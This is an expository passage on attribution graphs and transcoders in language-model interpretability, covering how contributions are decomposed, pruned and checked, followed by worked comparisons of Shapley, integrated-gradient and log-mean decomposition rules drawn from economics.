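The result of patching a head or an edge depends on the state of the rest of the network. An attribution graph avoids this dependence for single connections. It describes one prediction in terms of features instead of heads, and the inputs to each feature add up exactly, in any order. The inputs add up because researchers hold part of the network fixed and replace another part with a trained substitute. Different choices here can produce a different graph for the same prompt.

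### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the current form of the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The MLPs were the main obstacle, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and its nonlinearity makes its inputs interact. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but training penalises it for using many at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or an intention to name a sport.

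A feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues preferred, it also writes to the outputs of all later MLPs.

Putting transcoders in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or found very easy. That is too inaccurate for explaining individual predictions, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt:

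1. Run the original model and save each head's weights (its attention pattern) and the divisors from layer normalisation.
2. Run the transcoders on the saved activations to find the active features.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoders' prediction from the true MLP output. The remainder becomes an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation.
4. Hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed, and calculate the direct effect of every node on every later one.
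5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Each edge has the value:

direct effect = activation of the source × weight from source to target

An edge's weight covers every route between its two nodes that passes through no other feature, including routes through attention heads. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one set of edges runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from the name to features about basketball.

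### Why the contributions add up

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the input to each feature a linear function of the earlier nodes. One backward pass from a feature then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, which describes their open-source version of the method.

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, much as a shop might hold its price fixed. If the shop sells 12 loaves in the morning and 8 in the afternoon at 3 each, the revenue of 60 divides into 36 and 24, whichever sales the analyst counts first. But this calculation assigns no revenue to the price and doesn't explain why the price was 3. Similarly, the graph shows what a head copied from a position, but not why the head attended there.

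The graph also divides up a feature's whole input rather than the change in that input from a contrasting prompt, so the baseline is in effect zero. As a result, the graph can attribute much of the input to a component that does the same thing on every prompt.

Exact addition is not evidence that the features are good. If the transcoders had no active features, the error nodes would carry every MLP output in full, and the graph would still add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, likewise explains that the corrected model matches the original because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss.

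### A graph with two features

Suppose a token *s* affects the output through two features, *a* and *b*, with these weights:

- *s* to *a*: 0.5
- *s* to *b*: 0.2
- *a* to *b*: 0.4
- *a* to output: 1
- *b* to output: 2

If *s* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The output is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.5 for the path through *a* alone, 0.4 for the path through *b* alone and 0.4 for the path through *a* and then *b*. These three products also add up to 1.3.

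An effect of 0.9 passes through *a* (69% of the total) and 0.8 passes through *b* (62%). These percentages are not shares of a decomposition, because each counts the path that runs through both *a* and *b*.

The order of changes also matters if a researcher removes the features one at a time. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 0.9, and then setting *b* to zero lowers it by another 0.4. In the opposite order, removing *b* lowers it by 0.8 and removing *a* by 0.5. The effects depend on the order because one feature feeds the other, whereas each input to a single node contributes the same amount in any order.

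Thresholds can make the effect of removal even less predictable. If *b* is active only when its input exceeds 0.3, setting *a* to zero leaves *b* with an input of 0.2 and switches it off. The output then falls by 1.3, although only 0.9 passed through *a* in the graph.

Suppose another researcher's dictionary, or set of features, has no unit for *a*. The total stays the same if the 0.5 that went from *a* to the output becomes a direct connection from *s* to the output, and the weight from *s* to *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows this graph and two other ways to redraw the original.

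| Units in the graph | Paths from *s* to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | through *a*: 0.5; through *b*: 0.4; through *a* then *b*: 0.4 | 1.3 |
| *b* only | direct: 0.5; through *b*: 0.8 | 1.3 |
| *a* only | direct: 0.4; through *a*: 0.9 | 1.3 |
| *a* and *b* as one group | through the group: 1.3 | 1.3 |

The amount passing through *b* is 0.8 whether or not *a* is a separate unit, so that finding still holds after the first redrawing. The claim that *a* activates *b* depends on how the graph is drawn, because the connection appears only in the top row. Real dictionaries differ more than this. Two transcoders can learn entirely different features, in which case even the amount passing through one unit may have no counterpart in the other graph.

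In a real attribution graph, all of the following are the researcher's choices:

- **Dictionary:** the transcoder's size, its training and the random values from which training starts.
- **Reach:** whether a feature writes to one layer or to many.
- **Frozen parts:** usually the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors.
- **Signs:** how to rank nodes when some effects are negative.
- **Thresholds:** how many nodes and edges to keep.
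- **Groups:** which features to combine under one label.

### Pruning and supply chains

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output over paths of every length. They take the absolute value of each direct effect and divide by the sum for the receiving node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If the matrix *A* contains these shares, the influence of every node on every other is:

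*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

This is the series behind the Leontief inverse without its first term, and it sums over paths through the graph instead of supply chains. In the small graph, *a* directly supplies 0.5 of the output's 1.3, or 38.5%, and *b* supplies the other 61.5%. Half of *b*'s input comes from *a*, so *a*'s total influence is 38.5% + 30.8%, the same 69% as before.

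Economists trace supply chains in a similar way. Jacques Defourny and Erik Thorbecke introduced structural path analysis in 1984 because an entry in the inverse gives the whole effect of one sector on another but not the routes it takes. They divide each entry among the paths that visit no sector twice. A path's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it, times a multiplier for any loops it touches. In the earlier example of bakers and mills, the path from bread to flour has a product of 0.4. The loop back through the mills adds 4% per round, so the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.04), or about 1.042, and the total is 0.417. Connections in an attribution graph only run forwards, so there are no loops and a path's contribution is just the product.

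Unlike purchases between sectors, effects between features can be negative. Suppose three features contribute 10, −9 and 1 to an output of 2. Their shares are 50%, 45% and 5% if calculated from absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one could instead set negative effects to zero, which would make the shares 91%, 0% and 9%. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the feature with the negative effect ranks second or gets no share at all. Under either rule, the shares don't show that the effects of 10 and −9 almost cancel.

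By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The example in Hanna and colleagues' software uses 80% and 95%. A graph's completeness score is the share of its nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the graph traces to features or tokens. Error nodes and pruned nodes lower the score. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the node threshold changed the graph as follows.

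| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A node's absence from a published graph may therefore mean only that its influence fell below the cut-off.

### How much the error nodes hide

Researchers also report a replacement score, the share of the output's influence that they can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose a chain has three steps, and at each one 10% of the input comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73, because the error compounds across the steps.

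The replacement score therefore favours short chains. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". The completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Some of that gap may reflect length. With 10% error per step, a two-step chain would score 0.81 and a four-step chain 0.66, so we cannot conclude from a high score that the short chain is the right one.

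Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several ways to limit the number of active features, using the same 100 prompts for each. Three of these methods had replacement scores between 0.58 and 0.62 and completeness between 0.89 and 0.90.

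A graph can also have high completeness and still leave much unexplained. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and drew new graphs with the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the old features could no longer describe. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text, did not restore the replacement score. Anyone who reuses a transcoder after updating a model could miss the change by checking only completeness.

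Unusual prompts cause the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Two dictionaries on one prompt

When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", paths averaged 3.7 in length in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. One per-layer path consisted of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating one another in turn, which the cross-layer graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this alternation also occurs in the original model, the shorter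 graph misrepresents its mechanism.

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training rewards this kind of omission. They built a two-layer network with four on/off inputs in two pairs. It outputs yes if exactly one input in each pair is on. The first layer checks the pairs and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The original network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron, so the graph is wrong about the mechanism even though every output is right. A per-layer transcoder, whose features cannot write directly to later layers, did use the second layer.

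The sparsity penalty creates this incentive because it increases more when another feature activates than when an active feature writes to another layer. The penalty usually depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers incurs about three times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while nine separate features incur about nine times the penalty.

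Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in trained language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had them spread evenly across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs, but they came about equally from all depths in the per-layer graphs. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different developers, so other differences in training may have contributed to this difference.

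The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs combines with features for words about selling, which suggests that the model uses ordinary grammar and adds a small correction from memory. In the cross-layer graph, the features connect almost directly to individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the whole passage. The two graphs would lead an engineer to opposite conclusions about how the model would handle a slightly different licence.

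Interventions give some support to the per-layer account. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The features were also active in 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and in none of 20 control texts. But these results show only that the model can use such features. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may have memorised the passage, in which case the per-layer graph includes a step that didn't happen.

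In one of several objections on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for tests on inputs outside the original 16, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new cases. Lange replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as repeated addition and long multiplication give the same products by different steps. Whether the reader or Lange is right depends on the claim. To predict behaviour, a circuit only has to work on new inputs, but if the claim is that the model carries out an intermediate step, that step has to be in the model.

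Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the penalty makes such misses likely and more case studies were under way. A third reader had already tried the remedy that Lange and colleagues consider most promising, separately penalising the writing to each layer. In transcoders for Qwen 3, this remedy hardly changed how the active features were spread across layers.

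The evidence against cross-layer transcoders is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both kinds of replacement model, made the same changes in the original model, and compared the effects. The two kinds matched the direction of the original's response about equally well.

### Neurons instead of trained features

A researcher can also build the graph from the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public per-layer transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with similar reading and writing directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity and, for every transcoder but one, at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs. A model's neuron graph and transcoder graph therefore overlap considerably in late layers,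 but much less in early ones.

The features that copied neurons were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and they accounted for 13.7% of the activity. A graph built from retrained transcoders would probably contain many different nodes, even with the same model, data and prompt. Transcoders with another activation rule had a larger number of stable features that were not copies of neurons, so the exact proportions may not apply to other transcoders.

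But neurons have drawbacks too. Many respond to unrelated things when they are only moderately active, and they are poor at picking out specific phrases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while the transcoder had features specifically for the colour.

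An earlier study of the later-year task built a circuit from neurons and found that MLP neurons raised the scores of years after the starting year and lowered those of earlier ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Its most influential features also promoted large numbers, but some depended little on the starting year. One could promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire chose these features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. The dictionary may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

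In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) introduce UNPACK, which builds a graph from heads and MLPs without training anything. It holds fixed how strongly each head selects positions and each MLP selects neurons, then passes credit backwards to what a head copied and to what made it attend there. Chen and colleagues chose to weight a head's queries, keys and values equally, but they report similar results with other settings. On the name task, UNPACK recovered three known connections of the GPT-2 circuit. The expected group of heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better.

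UNPACK also gave high credit to first-layer components on every prompt, even those without the task. When the prompt had no repeated name, the circuit's heads lost much of their credit, but the first-layer components lost hardly any. This is the weakness of a zero baseline, and adding a contrasting prompt is a simple way to detect it.

### Explaining the attention patterns

For some prompts, the frozen attention patterns contain most of the explanation. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

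*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) filled this gap. A head's attention score is the product of what it reads at the current position and what it reads at the earlier one. Both are sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For the second "Aunt", important pairs involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features at "Sally" in only the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating the name and produced other names for aunts.

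The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to stop the repetition. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, because the frozen heads could no longer compensate. The number of heads that appear to matter therefore depends on what the researcher freezes.

Explaining attention in this way also makes the rest of the graph less exact. Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt studied. The pairs also explain a head's raw scores, but not how a higher score at one position reduces the head's attention to others. OpenMOSS developed another approach, in which trained units replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers it for Qwen3-1.7B.

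### Grouping features and testing the result

Published diagrams rarely show single features. A single step in a diagram, such as "say *during*", is often a group of narrower features that a researcher has combined by hand. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve. Grouping features hides any connections between them, as with *a* and *b* in the small graph.

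Newer methods make the grouping more repeatable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a clustering rule, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the task to a language model. A repeatable rule makes graphs easier to compare, but it is still one of many possible rules.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. Agreement was good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

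If the attention patterns stay frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to affect the next feature as the graph predicts, because the edge was calculated from the same fixed weights. Only the effects further along the chain test the graph. To support a claim about how the model normally behaves, a researcher has to repeat the test with the attention patterns free to respond.

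## Rules that give one answer for every ordering

Attribution graphs get round the choice of order by freezing part of the network. An analyst who wants everything to stay free to respond can instead average over the possible orders, or move all the parts at once. Three rules of this kind are in common use. In the bread example, where revenue rose by 40, they give nearly the same answer:

| Rule | Price | Loaves |
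|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15 | 25 |
| Straight-line rule | 15 | 25 |
| Log-mean weights | 14.8 | 25.2 |

The two orderings attributed 10 or 20 to the price, so all three rules give values near 15. The rules can differ far more in other cases, and their answers still depend on the baseline and on what the analyst counts as one part.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the first rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. A part's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all orderings. Each contribution depends only on which other parts have already changed, so the formula can run through sets of parts instead of orderings:

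share of *i* = sum over every set *S* without *i* of [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of parts, *s* is the number of parts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the effect of changing only the parts in *S*. The weight is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. In the example with two bread shops, the price contributes 10, 20 or 40, depending on its position. Each position is equally common, so the price's Shapley value is (10 + 20 + 40) / 3, or about 23.3 out of a total of 100.

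Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule has:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Labels don't matter, so two parts that do the same thing get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- If the outcome is the sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

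In the bread example, the rise of 40 has three pieces: 10 from the price alone, 20 from the loaves alone and an interaction of 10. The last property lets the analyst divide each piece separately. The loaves don't affect the first piece, so the price gets all of it, and the loaves get all of the second. The interaction needs both changes equally, so each gets 5. If an interaction needs three changes, each gets a third.

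The equal split comes from the property about labels rather than from any fact about bread, so an analyst who has a reason to treat the price and the loaves differently can reject it.

Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, reach the same rule from the idea that a part's share should be the amount lost when it is removed. In the bread example, removing the price change lowers revenue by 20 and removing the extra loaves lowers it by 30, so the losses add up to 50 instead of 40. Exactly one substitute measure, called the potential, has losses that add up to the correct total. It is 10 for the price change alone, 20 for the extra loaves alone and 35 for both. Removing the price change lowers the potential by 15 and removing the extra loaves lowers it by 25, which adds up to 40.

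Chantreuil and Trannoy wanted to divide income inequality among sources of income. The economist Anthony Shorrocks developed the same application, treating each input to a calculation as a player and the result as the proceeds. The method has since spread well beyond inequality. In a note published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Audoly and colleagues cite studies of disability insurance, differences in wealth by race and the explanatory power of variables in a regression, though they still consider the method underused.

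### The straight-line rule

Harrison and colleagues avoid choosing an order by dividing every change into equal instalments, say 100, and applying the changes together, one instalment at a time. Each part changes so little within an instalment that there is almost no interaction to divide. The first instalment raises the price of bread by 0.01 while the shop sells 10 loaves, which adds 0.1 to revenue. The last raises it by 0.01 while the shop sells 19.9 loaves, which adds 0.199. Over all the instalments, the price rise accounts for 14.95 of the added revenue and the rise in loaves sold accounts for 24.95. These add up to 39.9 of the total increase of 40, and the missing 0.1 shrinks as the instalments get smaller.

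With infinitely small instalments the sum becomes an integral. Let *t* run from 0 to 1, and let each part have the value *xᵢ* = old value + *t* × change. By the chain rule, the outcome *F* then changes at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = sum over all parts of (∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*) × (change in *xᵢ*)

Integrating the left side gives the total change, so the terms on the right are an exact decomposition:

share of *i* = (change in *xᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*) d*t*

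The slope of revenue with respect to the price is the number of loaves, 10 + 10*t*, which averages 15. The slope with respect to the loaves is the price, 2 + *t*, which averages 2.5, so the 10 extra loaves add 25 to revenue.

Harrison and colleagues suspected that someone had found this rule before them, but no colleague they asked could point to an earlier account. Game theorists already had the rule, which Sun and Sundararajan (2011) call the Aumann–Shapley method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. Machine-learning researchers call it integrated gradients. In their version, the parts are a network's inputs or internal values, and *F* is its output score.

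The derivation works for any smooth route from the old values to the new ones, but the shares depend on the route. If the number of loaves lags behind the price and follows 10 + 10*t*², the price's share is 13.3 instead of 15. Harrison and colleagues find the straight line natural because every part changes at a constant rate, though they accept that the best route may depend on the model. They exclude routes on which a part doubles back. Suppose the price rises to 5, the number of loaves then doubles, and the price finally falls to 3. The price adds 30 and then subtracts 40, so its share is −10 even though it ends higher than it started. Real prices often move like this, so a historical account may need to use the actual route.

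### Log-mean weights

The third rule works for totals that are products, or sums of products. It uses the logarithmic mean of two positive numbers:

*L*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) / ln(*a*/*b*)

If the two numbers are equal, the mean is that number. For revenues of 60 and 20 it is 40 / ln 3, or about 36.4. Turning the definition round, a change is the logarithmic mean times the logarithm of the ratio. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the change in revenue splits exactly:

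40 = 36.4 × ln(3/2) + 36.4 × ln(20/10) = 14.8 + 25.2

If the total adds up many products, such as sales of different goods, the analyst does this for each one and sums the results. This is the Montgomery form:

share of factor *f* = sum over all products of *L*(new value, old value) × ln(new *f* / old *f*)

The formula implicitly follows a route along which the price and the number of loaves each grow at a constant percentage rate. Revenue at time *t* is then 20 × 3*ᵗ*, which averages 36.4, and integrating along this route gives 14.8 and 25.2. Log-mean weights are therefore the straight-line rule applied to logarithms. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the analyst treats growth as occurring by steady amounts or steady percentages.

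In practice, averaging over orderings and using log-mean weights often give similar results. De Boer and Rodrigues divided the change in carbon dioxide emissions from Dutch industries between 2004 and 2005 among five factors. For electricity and gas supply, changes in emissions per unit of output accounted for −5,314 million kilograms under the average over orderings and −5,253 million under log-mean weights. For the next four largest emitters, the two rules differed by at most 5 million kilograms on any factor. De Boer (2008), in *Additive structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, also prefers log-mean weights, partly because the full average requires more calculations with each added factor.

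However, a ratio of a positive to a negative number has no logarithm, so the rule fails when a value changes sign, as values inside a neural network often do. De Boer and Rodrigues faced this problem with firms' stocks of goods, which can rise or fall, and had to spread the changes in stocks over other categories before using log-mean weights.

Zeros also cause trouble for log-mean weights, and the usual remedy is to replace them with a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻¹⁴. Suppose the shop starts with no customers and a listed price of 2, then sells 20 loaves at 3. The Shapley value attributes 10 of the 60 in new revenue to the price. Log-mean weights attribute 0.7 to it if the zero is replaced with 10⁻¹⁴, and less if the replacement is smaller.

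### Where the averages part company

The Shapley value and the straight-line rule give the same answer when the outcome is a quadratic function of the parts. Harrison and colleagues prove this one term at a time. A squared term involves a single part, which gets the whole change in that term under both rules. In a term such as *xy*, the contribution of *x* depends on the value of *y* when *x* changes. *y* has its old value in half the orderings and its new value in the other half, so the Shapley value uses the midpoint of the two. The average value of *y* along the straight line is the same midpoint.

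Sun and Sundararajan found that the two rules agree for all old and new values exactly when the function is multilinear, apart from terms that each involve a single part. In a multilinear function, no term contains a part raised to a power above one. Price × loaves × shops qualifies, and the straight-line rule also gives the price 23.3. For such functions, the rules' shared method is the only one that treats parts alike, ignores irrelevant ones, adds across sums, never gives a negative share to an increase that can only raise the function's value, and is unaffected by units and zero points, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit.

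The function *F* = 4*xy*(1 − *y*) falls outside this class, because multiplying it out gives a term in *xy*². Let *x* be the fraction of a town that knows about a shop, and *y* the price as a fraction of the most that anyone would pay. Nobody buys at the top price, so *F* behaves like revenue. Both *x* and *y* go from 0 to 1. Revenue is 0 at the start, after either change alone and at the end, so every ordering gives both variables 0. Along the straight line, where both equal *t*, the shares are:

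- share of *x* = ∫₀¹ 4*t*(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2/3
- share of *y* = ∫₀¹ 4*t*(1 − 2*t*) d*t* = −2/3

The straight line passes through moderate prices, where new customers bring in revenue that is lost as the price rises further. The orderings skip these prices because they jump from a price of zero to the top price. If an analyst moves both variables halfway, averages over the two orders, and does the same for the other half, the shares are 0.5 and −0.5. With ten steps instead of two, they are 0.66 and −0.66. Sun and Sundararajan explain that, for any reasonably smooth function, averaging over orders approaches the straight-line rule as the steps get smaller.

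Which answer is more useful depends on whether the intermediate states can occur. A straight line through a trade model describes a possible reform, because a government can halve a tariff, but a value halfway between a head's outputs on two prompts may never occur on any prompt.

In the Pacific trade study, the straight-line rule gave the internal package's cost to North America as 973 million dollars, while the average over orderings gave 2,039 million. The two methods differed by about as much for the inward package, 987 million, but by only 78 million for the outward one.

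Sun and Sundararajan also prove that, for a multilinear function, any route that doesn't double back gives the same shares as some weighted average of the orderings. The lowest and highest answers across orderings therefore bound the answers from all such routes, including the one behind log-mean weights. These bounds can fail for other functions. In the example with *xy*², every ordering gives 0 but the straight line gives 2/3, so the route can matter even when all the orderings give the same answer.

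### The baseline still matters

Sastre and Trannoy, in *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, divided inequality between British households in 1995 among three sources of income. They measured inequality by the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one household has everything. To switch a source off, they either removed that income completely or gave every household the average amount of it. Both columns of Shapley values average over all six orders:

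| Source | Share of all income | Shapley value, source removed | Shapley value, source equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 71.8% | 24.9% | 83.6% |
| Capital | 11.4% | 60.9% | 11.8% |
| Pensions, benefits and other transfers | 16.8% | 14.2% | 4.6% |

Capital income probably adds so much to inequality in the middle column because many households have little or none. If it were the only income, a few households would have nearly everything. Sastre and Trannoy prefer the equalised version, which is closer to what people usually mean by a source's effect on inequality.

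An analyst can also change the baseline without noticing. They might split each year's revenue between price and quantity, using zero as the baseline, and then subtract the earlier shares from the later ones. Suppose the price stays at 2 while the number of loaves rises from 10 to 20. The price gets half of each year's revenue, so its share rises from 10 to 20. The subtraction therefore gives the price a contribution of 10, although the price never changed. Sun and Sundararajan reject this method because it describes a move from the old values to zero and then to the new ones.

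### Splitting and merging parts

If the owner of the two bread shops reports only total loaves, which rose from 10 to 40, the price's Shapley value is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25. It was 23.3 when the number of shops and the loaves per shop were separate parts, so splitting total loaves into two parts changes the price's share. The straight-line rule also gives 25 and 23.3, because a straight line in total loaves is a different route from a straight line in shops and loaves per shop. Log-mean weights give the price 22.6 either way, because total loaves grew by a factor of 4, shops and loaves per shop each grew by a factor of 2, and the logarithm of 4 is twice the logarithm of 2.

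The effect can be much larger. In Sastre and Trannoy's data, with removal as the baseline, transfers accounted for 47.2% of inequality when earnings and capital counted as one source, 14.2% when they were listed separately, and −2.5% when earnings were split further into wages and self-employment income. With equalisation as the baseline, the figures were 5.5%, 4.6% and 4.1%, which was another reason to prefer that baseline.

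One could require that a source's share not depend on how many other sources the analyst lists. Shorrocks had shown earlier that only one rule meets this requirement and five other plausible ones. That rule gives each source the same percentage whatever the measure of inequality. Chantreuil and Trannoy object that different measures should be able to give different percentages. In their example with ten people, one of two sources accounts for 59.9% of the variance but 52.3% of the Gini index, because the variance is more sensitive to gaps between the richest people.

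The Owen value, Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value, is a compromise. The analyst first sorts the parts into groups, and the average includes only orderings in which the members of a group change one directly after another. If the number of shops and the loaves per shop form a group, the price has to come first or last, which leaves four of the six orderings. The price gets 25, as if the group were one part, and the other two get 37.5 each. Splitting the group further no longer changes the price's share, but the analyst still has to choose the groups.

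Under the straight-line rule, a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. When Harrison and colleagues divided two of the trade packages among nine regions, the third package's contribution to North American welfare stayed at 13,608 million dollars. This holds only if the underlying variables stay the same, because replacing two of them with their product, as in the total loaves example, changes the route.

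Merging the data can even reverse the sign of a share. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on two kinds of advertisement. The price per click doubles for both, from 1 dollar to 2 dollars and from 1 cent to 2 cents. Clicks on the expensive kind stay at 100, while clicks on the cheap kind rise from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises by 299 dollars. If the analyst treats the two kinds separately, the price rises account for 150.50 dollars of that increase. If the analyst merges them first, the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents, and the share assigned to price is −2,397 dollars. Sun and Sundararajan recommend calculating the shares for each kind before merging.

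### Allowing only some orders

The Owen value leaves out orderings that break up a group. On a rival view, analysts should also leave out orderings that contradict a known sequence of causes or policies. Suppose a training course raises a worker's wage by 4, and follow-up coaching adds another 2 but does nothing for people who haven't taken the course. The Shapley values are 5 for the course and 1 for the coaching. If the coaching always comes afterwards, only one order is possible, and it gives 4 for the course and 2 for the coaching. An official deciding whether to add coaching to an existing course needs the figure of 2, because that is how much the coaching would raise the wage.

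This view gives up only the equal treatment of parts. When the orderings are weighted unequally, even with some weights set to zero, the parts' averages still add up to the total and the other properties still hold. The choice of weights can change the averages a lot. In the trade study, averaging over only the two orders in which the rest of the world opens its markets last raises the internal package's average cost from $2,039 million to $4,668 million.

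Sastre and Trannoy similarly object that both the Shapley and the Owen value use combinations they think have little economic meaning, such as an income made up of earnings and transfers but no capital income. Their preferred "nested" rule first calculates each group's Shapley value. It then calculates a share for each member using only combinations within the group, and splits any difference between the sum of these shares and the group's value equally among the members. Under this rule, earnings account for 89.0% of British inequality and capital for 5.5%, compared with 83.1% and 11.4% under the Owen value.

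But Sastre and Trannoy's results also show how hard it is to agree on a structure. State pensions and unemployment benefits are transfers, but they often depend on past wages, so one could also group them with income from work. Their share of inequality is 3.8% when they are grouped with transfers and −1.8% when they are grouped with income from work. When Sastre and Trannoy added taxes to the structure, the share of capital income went from 5.5% to −2.7%.

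A rule that restricts the orders usually also fails the time-reversal test. If the government later withdraws the course and then the coaching, the course accounts for a loss of 6 and the coaching for none. Defenders can answer that ending a programme is a different event from starting one, which seems right for a policy with real dates. This defence is weaker for a causal sequence inside a system. An early attention head can influence a later one, but an experimenter can patch either of them first, and the direction of influence doesn't determine how to divide an effect that needs both.

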